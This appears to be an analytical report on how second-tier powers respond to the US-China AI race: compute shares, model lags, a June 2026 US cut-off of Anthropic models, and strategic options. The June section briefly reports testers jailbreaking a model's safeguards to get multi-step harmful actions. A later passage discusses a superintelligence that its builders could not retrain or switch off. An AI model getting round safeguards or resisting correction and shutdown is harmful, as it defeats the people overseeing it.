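# How second-tier powers respond to an AI race they expect to lose

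## Which states are behind in AI, and how far?

The United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, every model at the very front since 2023 has come from an American developer, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Other countries buy access to these models, run the ones that developers give away, or build weaker ones at home. Governments care about this because they expect the best models to matter for growth, cyber operations and war, and a state without them has to depend on one that does have them.

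In this report, a second-tier power is a state with real military, economic or technical weight that does not build the most capable AI models. This covers every such state except the two leaders, the United States and China. "Second-tier" refers only to a state's position in AI. Most think tanks prefer "middle power", an older and vaguer term. Diplomats use it for countries like Canada or Australia, which have influence without being great powers, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) extends it to states that depend on American and Chinese AI.

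Russia has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it is far behind the leaders in AI. Calling it a "middle power" hides the fact that it can react to losing the race in ways that Canada can't. The four states this account follows, Russia, France, India and Israel, all have nuclear weapons, but they are much less alike in their chips, money and allies.

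### What a frontier model takes

The scarcest input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing they deliver. Developers need it to run preliminary experiments, train models and serve them to users. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world total at about 17.1 million. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of that total, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes almost every leading AI chip.

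Second-tier powers get very little of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined.

Besides chips, AI computing requires buildings, electricity and the money to pay for them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, about 2% of US GDP. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe will reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (TechCentral.ie,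 2026) reports that high financing costs and energy shortages forced developers in Russia to suspend 38 data-centre projects over three years.

Researchers matter too, and they can move between countries. Access to data probably differs least. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words), many of them from the public web, which a developer in Moscow can download about as easily as one in California. Good human-written text may run out for everyone, and one set of projections that Stanford HAI cites puts that between 2026 and 2032.

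### What a follower can borrow

A state that can't afford all this can still build on somebody else's work. The simplest way is to take an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. The state then skips the initial training, which is the most expensive stage, and pays only for further training on its own language, documents or tasks.

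T-Bank, a Russian bank, took the open Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained them further on Russian-language text, and released the results under its own name. The bank says that building on existing models saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. T-Bank can keep the Qwen version it has forever, but it depends on Alibaba for newer versions, which Alibaba has no obligation to publish.

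Distillation works even when the stronger model is closed. The follower sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The follower picks up by imitation what the stronger model's developer learned through expensive trial and error. The technique needs access to the stronger model's outputs, so the developer can try to detect and block it. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) counts successful blocking by the leaders among the things that would leave other states furthest behind. Distillation is also better for following than for overtaking, since the weaker model learns to reproduce what the stronger one already does.

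Since January 2026, the best free, open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Any state with enough chips to run such a model can therefore be less than a year behind in using AI, even if it has never trained a model. These lags don't measure how far behind it is in building AI.

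### The four states beside the leaders

The warhead estimates below come from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. This report takes the figures for China and India secondhand from Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), and the rest secondhand from Oneindia. The information on Russia's chip supply comes from bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, and the names of Russia's models come from Gateway House, an Indian think tank.

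| | United States | China | Russia | France | India | Israel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | within the remaining 18% | within the remaining 18% | within the remaining 18% | within the remaining 18% | Epoch AI |
| Best-known models | GPT, Claude, Gemini | Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek | GigaChat, YandexGPT | Mistral | Sarvam | Jamba | Gateway House for Russia; otherwise common knowledge |
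| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | no figure | 1 | no figure | no figure | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | not among the 15 countries listed | $4.4bn | $4.1bn | $3.6bn | Stanford HAI |
| Top AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | outside the dataset | no figure | 18,820 | 50,460 | 5,190 | Stanford HAI |
| Access to American AI chips | domestic supply | limited by export controls; some smuggling | embargo since 2022 | legal purchase | legal purchase | legal purchase | Epoch AI for China; bne IntelliNews for Russia |
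| Warheads in military stockpile, January 2026 | about 3,700 | about 620 | about 4,400 | about 290 | about 190 | about 90, undeclared | Vision IAS; Oneindia |

None of these rows is fully reliable. The compute shares are based on customs records, which miss smuggled chips or assign them to the wrong country, and the scale of smuggling is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025. Other rankings are less reliable still. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 39.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States alone, more than twice Stanford HAI's total for the whole world, presumably because it counts clusters that have not been built yet.

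A chip's location also doesn't show who controls it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate what a country's own companies do from what foreign owners do on its soil, and warn that neither proves government control. In India, for example, Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure and will own the data centres. That pledge is over four times India's figure in the investment row, which covers only funding for AI companies.

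The investment row counts only private money, which is partly why it wrongly makes China look like a second-tier power. France, India and Israel together drew $12.0 billion in 2025, almost as much as China. But Chinese government funds also put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Including public money would raise France's total much less, since its public AI contracts came to $320 million over 2013–2024, according to Stanford HAI.

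The count of authors and inventors overstates India's strength and understates Israel's. India has a comparatively low share of PhD holders and had the largest net outflow of authors and inventors in 2025. Israel has 52 authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States and 27 in France. China is missing because the firm that compiled the data doesn't cover it. An Economist count reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) shows China and the United States far ahead of all other countries in top researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

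The table lists the best-known model families and doesn't rank them. The count of notable models comes from a hand-picked database and a chart of selected countries, so a missing figure doesn't mean a country had none. South Korea had five, more than any other second-tier power.

The row on chip access shows what is legal, which could change quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration proposed sorting countries into tiers, with France in the first and India and Israel in the second. Harithas (2025) objected that the United States would be deliberately keeping second-tier buyers a generation behind, and that they would resist. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May. The row also omits quantities, and permission to buy chips is of little use to a state that can't pay for or power them.

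The nuclear figures are most reliable for Russia and the United States, which have exchanged data under treaties, and least reliable for Israel, which has never admitted to having a bomb. Oneindia's version of the SIPRI table has at least one error, since it gives India 172 warheads where Vision IAS gives 190. Its French and Israeli entries may also be off by a few warheads, which wouldn't affect anything that follows.

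### Months on a benchmark, years in compute

Russian industry leaders put their country about six months behind its competitors in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts the lag at three to five years. Industry leaders have a motive to understate the gap, but both figures could be roughly right because they may describe different things.

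Compute is the easier one to work out. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's stock grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a leader has $R$ times as much compute as a follower, and its stock grows at that rate, then it had the follower's present amount $t$ years ago, where

$$3.3^{t} = R, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln 3.3}.$$

China has 10% of the world's compute and the United States has 72%, so $R$ is about 7 and $t$ is about 1.7 years. A state with 1% would be 3.6 years behind the United States. If every country outside the two leaders pooled their chips, they would still be 1.2 years behind. These estimates are rough, because they use shares of everything acquired since 2022 and the American stock has been growing a little faster than the world's, but the orders of magnitude should hold. A follower has to multiply its own stock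 3.3-fold every year just to stay 3.6 years behind, so the lag is not the time it would take to catch up.

Russia is almost certainly below 1%. It has had no lawful supply of Nvidia's main AI chips since 2022. Its grey imports, which come through third countries without the maker's consent, fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews, citing Novaya Gazeta. The Russian manufacturer Delta Computers' largest advertised server holds up to 20 Nvidia accelerators, so fifty of them would hold at most 1,000 chips. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024, according to RFE/RL (2025). Chinese suppliers serve domestic customers first, and Russia's own Baikal accelerators are not due until about 2029 or 2030.

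People in Moscow can talk of a six-month gap partly because a benchmark tests whether one copy of a model can answer a set of questions, and matching a level that others have already reached takes far fewer resources than getting there first. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, a small open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful work on its data. But compute determines how many copies of a model a state can run at once, how many experiments its researchers can try, and how soon it can train the next model. A state with a million chips could therefore do far more work with the same model than a state with a thousand.

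The usual way of measuring the lag also makes it look small. It measures the time between the release of an open model and the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, so the method gives a lag of 3.4 months. But the best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the method doesn't estimate how long an open model would need to reach that score.

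### Is the gap closing?

There is decent evidence that the gap between released American and Chinese models has narrowed a good deal. In May 2023 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, depending on the test. By this year's AI Index the gap had shrunk to 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Some of that narrowing may be an artefact, since scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. But British government testers also found open-weight models closing in on the frontier in cyber capabilities, and put them four to seven months behind, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. This helps second-tier powers directly, because open-weight models are the ones they can take.

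America's lead in compute is growing. Its share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's data. China has nearly a fifth of the world's AI chips but only a tenth of their total performance, because so many of its chips are weak. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Since China is losing ground despite its resources, France and India seem unlikely to gain any.

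The lag of open-weight models may also have grown slightly. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, and the current estimate is four. The difference is about one point on the index and could easily be noise.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading states' developers have stronger ones they haven't released. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI infers that the true lag behind closed models may therefore exceed four months, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. For example, Winter-Levy describes Claude Mythos as Anthropic's most advanced model and Claude Fable as a more limited version for the public, so a state that compared its own best model with Fable would underestimate its lag behind Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was offering Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, until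 Washington briefly cut off foreign access to both models in June.

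## Do these governments expect to lose, and what would losing mean?

Governments seldom say they expect to lose, and with AI it isn't obvious what losing would mean. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, neither superpower has a clearly stated idea of what winning would mean, mostly because people within each still disagree about it. A state that trails in frontier models might therefore be unconcerned or alarmed, depending on what it thinks the leader stands to gain. Vladimir Putin has spoken publicly about this for nine years, and his message has changed.

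### Putin in 2017 and in 2026

In September 2017 Putin told students that in AI "the leader in this sphere will be the ruler of the world", according to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence* (2017). In a less famous part of the talk, reported in CGTN's *Putin*, he said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its knowledge of AI. He spoke as though Russia might develop AI knowledge worth sharing.

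Putin's later speeches were more defensive. In 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable and promised money for supercomputers (GZERO Media, *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*). In November 2025 he said that leading countries were competing for their own language models (TASS, *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*). He also called home-grown models vital to Russian sovereignty (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, Reuters, 2025).

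On 26 November 2026 Putin returned to his "ruler of the world" remark at AI Journey, the Russian bank Sber's annual conference. He said that the situation had changed radically and that even the newest generation of AI no longer guarantees technological superiority or lasting development. In his view, a country that wants to lead has to get people and autonomous systems working together, and reorganise its management, industry and social services to do so. The fullest quotation is in *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026), from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ. INFOX.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) reported the opposite, that AI leaders will rule the world, apparently mistaking his recollection of the old remark for a new one.

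РБК's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) treats the speech as a revision of his 2017 statement. He may really have changed his mind. Turkish state agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı* reports his reasons: advanced models keep getting more expensive, nobody can guarantee that the investment will pay off, and Russia is short of workers whom AI could replace. Similar doubts exist outside Russia. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* tells middle powers that frontier AI was "a race they were never going to win", and that their advantage is having working economies and bureaucracies to transform.

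The other possibility is that Russia was playing down a contest it is losing. A week earlier, after meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Putin claimed a "global advantage" for Russia in AI, according to RT на русском's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The advantage was energy, Аль-Юсифи (2026) reported in *Путин* for the broadcaster Vesti. But energy shortages have been holding up Russian data centres, and on 26 November Putin said Russia needed more generating capacity and better grids. Within a week he had named two different keys to success in AI, and neither was having the best models, which Russia lacks.

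In 2017 Putin said that leading in AI would be enough to rule the world. In November 2026 he said that having the best AI isn't enough to lead, which is a narrower claim than the headlines made because it leaves open whether a country could lead without it. РИА Новости's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026) reports that he also repeated old worries in that speech, warning that AI may become a more powerful means of doing harm, including military harm.

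The sentence that made the news seems better explained as an attempt to play down the contest, though the interest in putting AI to work may well be sincere. Russia's spending can't settle the question, because it would look much the same whatever Putin believes. Russia never built compute on the scale that the 2017 remark would have justified, and the chip embargo now prevents it from doing so.

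### France, India and Israel

The other three governments have sounded more confident. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, most of it private, and said that, relative to the country's size, it was equivalent to Stargate, the American data-centre programme. At Davos in January 2026 the head of the International Monetary Fund put India in a second group of AI powers. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, objected that it belonged in the first, and argued that fairly small models can do most useful work. Putin said something similar ten months later, but India, unlike Russia, can buy American chips. Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that AI might bring wars on an unimaginable scale or machines that control people, but he also expected Israeli AI to help all of humanity.

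None of the three conceded defeat or promised to overtake the United States or China. They all spoke before June 2026, when Washington showed how quickly it could cut them off.

The sums involved are better evidence of what these governments can expect. According to Tom Reed, who interviewed him, the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht estimates that a serious attempt by a group of allied democracies to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, about ten times what private investors put into AI companies in France, India and Israel together in 2025. The private investment figure leaves out most data centres, but that probably doesn't account for a tenfold gap. Macron's €109 billion would narrow the gap if investors spent it all, though much of it would pay for buildings that foreign companies own.

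None of the four governments is spending as if it intends to win, but that doesn't show that they expect to lose. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that governments outside the two leading countries don't grasp how far and how fast AI is moving, and are damaging their own positions as a result. If he is right, some of them have never forecast the outcome. A government might also stay out of the race because it thinks winning would bring little benefit. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, and these governments seem to budget as if they agree. Whether they fear losing depends on which kind of loss they have in mind.

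A state could lose by depending on foreign suppliers who can cut it off. It could grow poorer relative to the leaders. Or it could face a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states. These outcomes differ greatly in severity, and only dependence has been tested publicly so far.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It limited Mythos, the stronger model, mostly to vetted organisations. It built Fable on Mythos and added safeguards to stop the public from using Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a way around those safeguards within hours of getting access. After two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable to take several harmful steps in a row.

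Washington's alarm may have come from a different report. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon's researchers used Fable to get information that could help in cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury secretary about it. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined.

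On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the company complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. It called the jailbreak narrow, said the same method would probably work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and argued that such a standard would stop all new releases by all frontier developers.

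The order was a new kind of control, since American export controls had until then mainly covered chips and other hardware, as Martin's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) points out. If Washington withdraws permission, a chip already in a French data centre keeps working, but French users lose access to a model that runs on American servers.

Allied politicians reacted angrily. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and said sovereignty was now "more about code than cannons". In France, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, two prominent right-wing politicians who weren't speaking for the government, called the ban a wake-up call and urged Europeans to back domestic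 companies such as Mistral. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, found it absurd that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain.

Ball also couldn't tell whether the motive was national security or a wish to punish Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February over military uses of its models. Allied governments should find the second motive more worrying, because they can try to reassure Washington about their own security but can do nothing about its quarrel with Anthropic.

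According to Winter-Levy, the administration also appears to have pressed OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, before lifting the restrictions on both companies. Allies have regained access, but they can no longer assume they will always have it.

Foreign users who were cut off could still use Opus 4.8, rival American models, or open-weight models a few months behind. They lost the frontier premium, which is the gap in usefulness between the best models and the cheap or open alternatives, and they had the trouble of switching overnight. In June that was a serious nuisance for a hospital in the middle of a research project, but bearable for a state. The same letter would have done much more damage if the alternatives had been three years behind.

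Russia probably lost the least, since the big American developers don't offer their models there, but it draws the same lesson. In the November speech Putin said that Russia mustn't again end up in a position where somebody presses a button and everything stops working, presumably a reference to the foreign suppliers that left after the invasion of Ukraine. He also argued that dependence can do harm even while the supply continues, because models trained on foreign values shape how millions of people think without their noticing. This fear is part of the case for Russia's policy of building sovereign models, and it would apply even to a free Chinese model running on a Russian server.

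### Relative economic decline

Leicht expects frontier AI to become a basic input to the economy, with the countries that own it pulling further ahead while the rest remain customers. The customers' relative decline would be slow at first. If AI let a leader's economy grow two percentage points a year faster than a follower's, the leader's economy would grow by about 50% relative to the follower's in twenty years. The follower could be richer than ever by then and still have much less bargaining power. Leicht worries that the dominant power may then want land, a military base or a resource, and the follower will have no economic means of refusing.

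Ownership matters as well as growth. If American companies do much of the work in an Indian or French economy, the profits go abroad and the host government loses much of its leverage over the companies.

Most of the gain from a general-purpose technology may go to whoever uses it well, even if someone else built it. A firm in Lyon needs a model that is good enough for its accounts, and if several suppliers offer one, competition will keep the price low. The Foundation for American Innovation's advice to middle powers rests on a similar argument. The argument holds only if the alternatives to the leading models stay close to the frontier and the country has enough chips to run many copies of them. Even then, a state could decline because its own firms and ministries were slow to change, which no supplier can fix. Putin's talk of rebuilding the economy around AI makes good sense as an answer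 to this problem, whatever his motives for dismissing the newest models.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The worst form of losing starts with AI taking over AI research. People still do much of the work of designing new models, so a country with good researchers can partly keep up with the leader. Once AI systems do most of that work, the country with the best AI also has the best researchers, and it develops its next model sooner.

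A follower could then keep the same distance in time and still fall hopelessly behind in ability. Suppose that some measure of useful capability doubles every $d$ months, and the follower trails by $\tau$ months. The leader's capability is then larger by a factor of

$$2^{\tau/d}.$$

Chinese models trail the leader by seven months on average. With that lag held fixed, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.5 if capability doubles every year, 5 if it doubles every three months, and 128 if it doubles every month. This is a toy calculation, and nobody has a good unit for "capability", but it shows why people who agree about the current gap in months can disagree completely about how dangerous it is. Much of their disagreement is about the doubling time, $d$.

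According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, many people who run frontier labs think that models will keep improving predictably as developers add data and compute. If so, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform the strategic landscape. Other researchers are more sceptical, and Segal warns that the field may still need breakthroughs and could hit unexpected bottlenecks. Automated researchers, for example, would need chips for their experiments, and a factory takes time to build however capable its designer.

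A country with even a huge lead in software would have to turn it into a lead in something it could use to coerce other states. That might mean cyberattacks that disable an enemy's command systems, or weapons good enough to find and destroy its nuclear forces. The hardest part of the question is whether nuclear weapons would still protect a state like Russia or France. The leading country would also gain nothing from a system it couldn't control. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* says that Washington or Beijing might lose power as well as gain it when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) arrives.

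If a leader in the AI race did get a decisive advantage, there would be no limit to how much everyone else could lose. The winner's allies would be safer than its enemies, but only while it stayed friendly, because they could do nothing if it broke its promises. A state that saw this coming might even consider a preventive attack. In the public statements quoted here from the four governments, Putin came closest to expecting such an outcome, in 2017, and he has since backed away from that view. The people who do expect it are mainly the heads of AI labs and some analysts.

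### The Carnegie matrix

Winter-Levy's scheme for the Carnegie Endowment sorts four possible futures by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. Chokepoint World is explicitly the one with fast progress and a large premium, while the positions of the other three have to be inferred from their names.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
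| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Adopt for Advantage, a second-tier power loses little by being behind. Good models are cheap, they don't change much from year to year, and governments have time to put them to use. This is roughly the world that Putin described in November and Vaishnaw in January.

Transform or Die describes a future in which models stay cheap but states have little time to adapt. A state could still bear being cut off by one supplier, because it could turn to others. The danger is relative decline, which would be worst for states with rigid labour markets, weak power grids or too few chips, even if they had good access to models.

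In Tiered Access, the best models are much better than the rest, and their owners can ration them. Depending on those owners is then a serious disadvantage, and a repeat of June would do harm. States on the lower tiers could decline as a result. Slow progress should at least give them some years to find another supplier or build something of their own.

Chokepoint World combines all three kinds of loss and is the only one of the four where a decisive strategic advantage looks likely. In this world, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy. The developers learn to block distillation and protect their methods, America keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese models widens quickly. As the models gain cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, American security agencies push to limit who gets them. Allies might negotiate access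 for their government agencies, but the public would get weaker models. Putin's 2017 remark fits this scenario much better than his 2026 speech does.

Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of such a regime in the June order. The evidence on the premium is more mixed. The short lag of open-weight models favours the left-hand column, while America's growing lead in compute and its unreleased models favour the right. A government also shouldn't treat the four boxes as equally likely. If progress comes mainly from spending more on compute, the spending that speeds it up will also widen the gap between those who can afford it and those who can't, so fast progress would be a reason to expect a large premium.

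## What can a state do in a race it cannot win?

A second-tier power can respond to a leader's advantage in AI in eight main ways. It can try to catch up. It can respond asymmetrically, countering the leader's strength with cheaper means of a different kind. It can use nuclear compensation, relying more on nuclear weapons to offset its weakness. It can act as a spoiler, trying to stop, slow or devalue the lead without expecting to lead itself. It can also specialise in a niche that the leaders need, hedge by keeping ties with several suppliers, side with one leader, or coordinate with other followers.

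In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Dean Ball urge middle powers to concentrate on adopting AI well. That is probably good advice, but it isn't a ninth response, because a state would gain from using AI well even if nobody were ahead of it, and it can do so alongside any of the eight.

### Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

International relations scholars have older names for some of these responses. A state balances when it builds up strength against a powerful or threatening state, either with its own arms or through alliances. It bandwagons when it joins the state it fears. It hedges when it avoids committing to either side and insures against both.

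Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), expected weaker states to balance against the stronger side because it is the one that threatens them. Stephen Walt amended this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats, which depend on distance and intentions as well as power. On Walt's account, France has less reason than Russia to balance against the United States, although both face the same American lead.

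Catching up, asymmetric response and nuclear compensation are ways of balancing alone, and coordinating is a way of balancing with others. Siding with a leader is often balancing too, although it looks like bandwagoning. If Japan sides with Washington because it fears Beijing, it is balancing against China. Spoiling and niche specialisation don't fit well into the old scheme of balancing and bandwagoning, because a spoiler can weaken the leader without becoming stronger, and a specialist tries to make the leader depend on it.

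Allying against the strongest state also works less well in AI than it did in Europe's old wars, when a coalition of weaker states could sometimes match it. Even a coalition of every other state, including China, would have only 28% of the world's AI compute, compared with America's 72%.

People who study AI have given hedging more attention. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, side with a power only on selected issues, and mediate between rival sets of rules. This kind of hedging takes skill and constant work.

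### Telling the responses apart

The same policy can belong to different responses, depending on what the government wants from it. South Korea pays domestic consortia to compete at building models, and its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese. Brookings points out that the Korean models aren't on par with the best. Seoul is trying to catch up and failing if it wants parity, but if it wants models that nobody abroad can switch off, the programme is a hedge and Seoul may already have what it wants. The coalition project that Leicht estimates would cost $500 billion would be a true attempt to catch up. The research group Forethought advises middle powers against trying, because overtaking or even matching the United States looks too hard.

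A classic asymmetric response came from the Soviet Union in the 1980s. After Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, many Soviet scientists advised their government to defeat it with decoys and extra warheads, which would cost far less than a Soviet shield. The case is hard to classify because the means were nuclear. In nuclear compensation, a state gives its nuclear weapons a new role, such as covering for weak conventional forces. The Soviet plan was not nuclear compensation because it would have preserved the role Moscow's missiles already had.

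By that test, a state that merely keeps its arsenal isn't compensating either. Forethought advises middle powers to maintain a second-strike force (nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate) for the bargaining power it brings. France, which has had one for decades, would be compensating if it began to threaten nuclear retaliation for, say, an AI-enabled cyberattack. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) questions whether nuclear threats could restrain a leader's AI programme, because any red line would be "hazy" and the punishment all or nothing. It would be hard to say which training run justified a nuclear war.

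Forethought also proposes an aggressive form of siding with a leader. Late in the race, America's allies would demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access to its AI. Washington might not distinguish this from spoiling, since a saboteur would want the same device. But the allies would be using it to enforce a bargain, and would be happy for the United States to keep its lead as long as it shared the results.

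The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. No state has a better niche than the Netherlands, yet American export rules also apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. A niche gives a government leverage only if that government can decide for itself whom to supply. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, goes further and calls the idea that Europe should combine its industrial expertise with American frontier models a recipe for further capture. The objection is fair where the specialist needs the leader's models more than the leader needs the specialist's expertise. It applies less to ASML, which the chip industry can't yet replace.

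Kazakhstan is the hard case for hedging. According to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*, it is the only country to have joined both Pax Silica, an American-led AI initiative covering supply chains from minerals to models, and its Chinese-led rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that it needs technology from both sides and wants a say in the rules.

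In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It isn't clear whether anyone sent it. If Washington enforced such a rule, Kazakhstan's two memberships would no longer work as a hedge. As Brookings notes, the letter never names China, so the rule could also cover projects that followers set up among themselves.

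The United Arab Emirates sided with the United States from a strong position. According to Chatham House, the country gave up hopes of full technological independence and used its money and energy to win access to advanced models and a place in the Stargate data-centre programme. This is siding with a leader on good terms rather than filling a niche, because Washington can find money and energy elsewhere, if less conveniently, while the Emirates would struggle to replace American chips and models.

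Coordinating can serve almost any of the other aims. For example, the EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, soon after the Anthropic cut-off, although France had at first opposed joining. In this case, the member states agreed to move closer to a leader.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the riskiest version of siding with a leader, in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins the race to superintelligence. The paper focuses on AI that takes over most AI research, and it assumes that no international agreement stops the race. Under those conditions, middle powers can neither compete with the leaders nor reliably deter them, so an alliance may be their best option.

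For the wager to pay off, the patron has to win the race, avoid a devastating war with its rivals and keep control of its own AI. Afterwards it also has to respect its ally's sovereignty. If $w$, $n$, $c$ and $r$ are the probabilities of these four things, each assuming that the previous ones went well, then the chance that the ally comes out safely is

$$t = w \times n \times c \times r.$$

Even moderate doubts lower $t$ sharply. If each probability is 0.8, $t$ is 0.41, and if each is 0.7, it is 0.24. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why an ally could trust Washington's intentions and still think the wager is a bad one.

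The last step is the hardest to insure against. An ally can withhold chips, bases or diplomatic support before its patron has superintelligence, but the patron may not need any of them afterwards.

Forethought proposes that middle powers use their leverage early by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, buying stakes in the AI companies, and keeping open the option of selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They would also press the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to help crush other countries. Forethought concedes that for this promise to bind, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one, and that Americans might reasonably think that insane. Other states would also find the promise very hard to verify. The early bargaining therefore seems useful, but the guarantee would still rest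 mostly on goodwill.

The June cut-off is weak evidence about that goodwill. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that the order treated Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy like everyone else, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. But Washington soon lifted the order, and interrupting a subscription is much less serious than violating a country's sovereignty.

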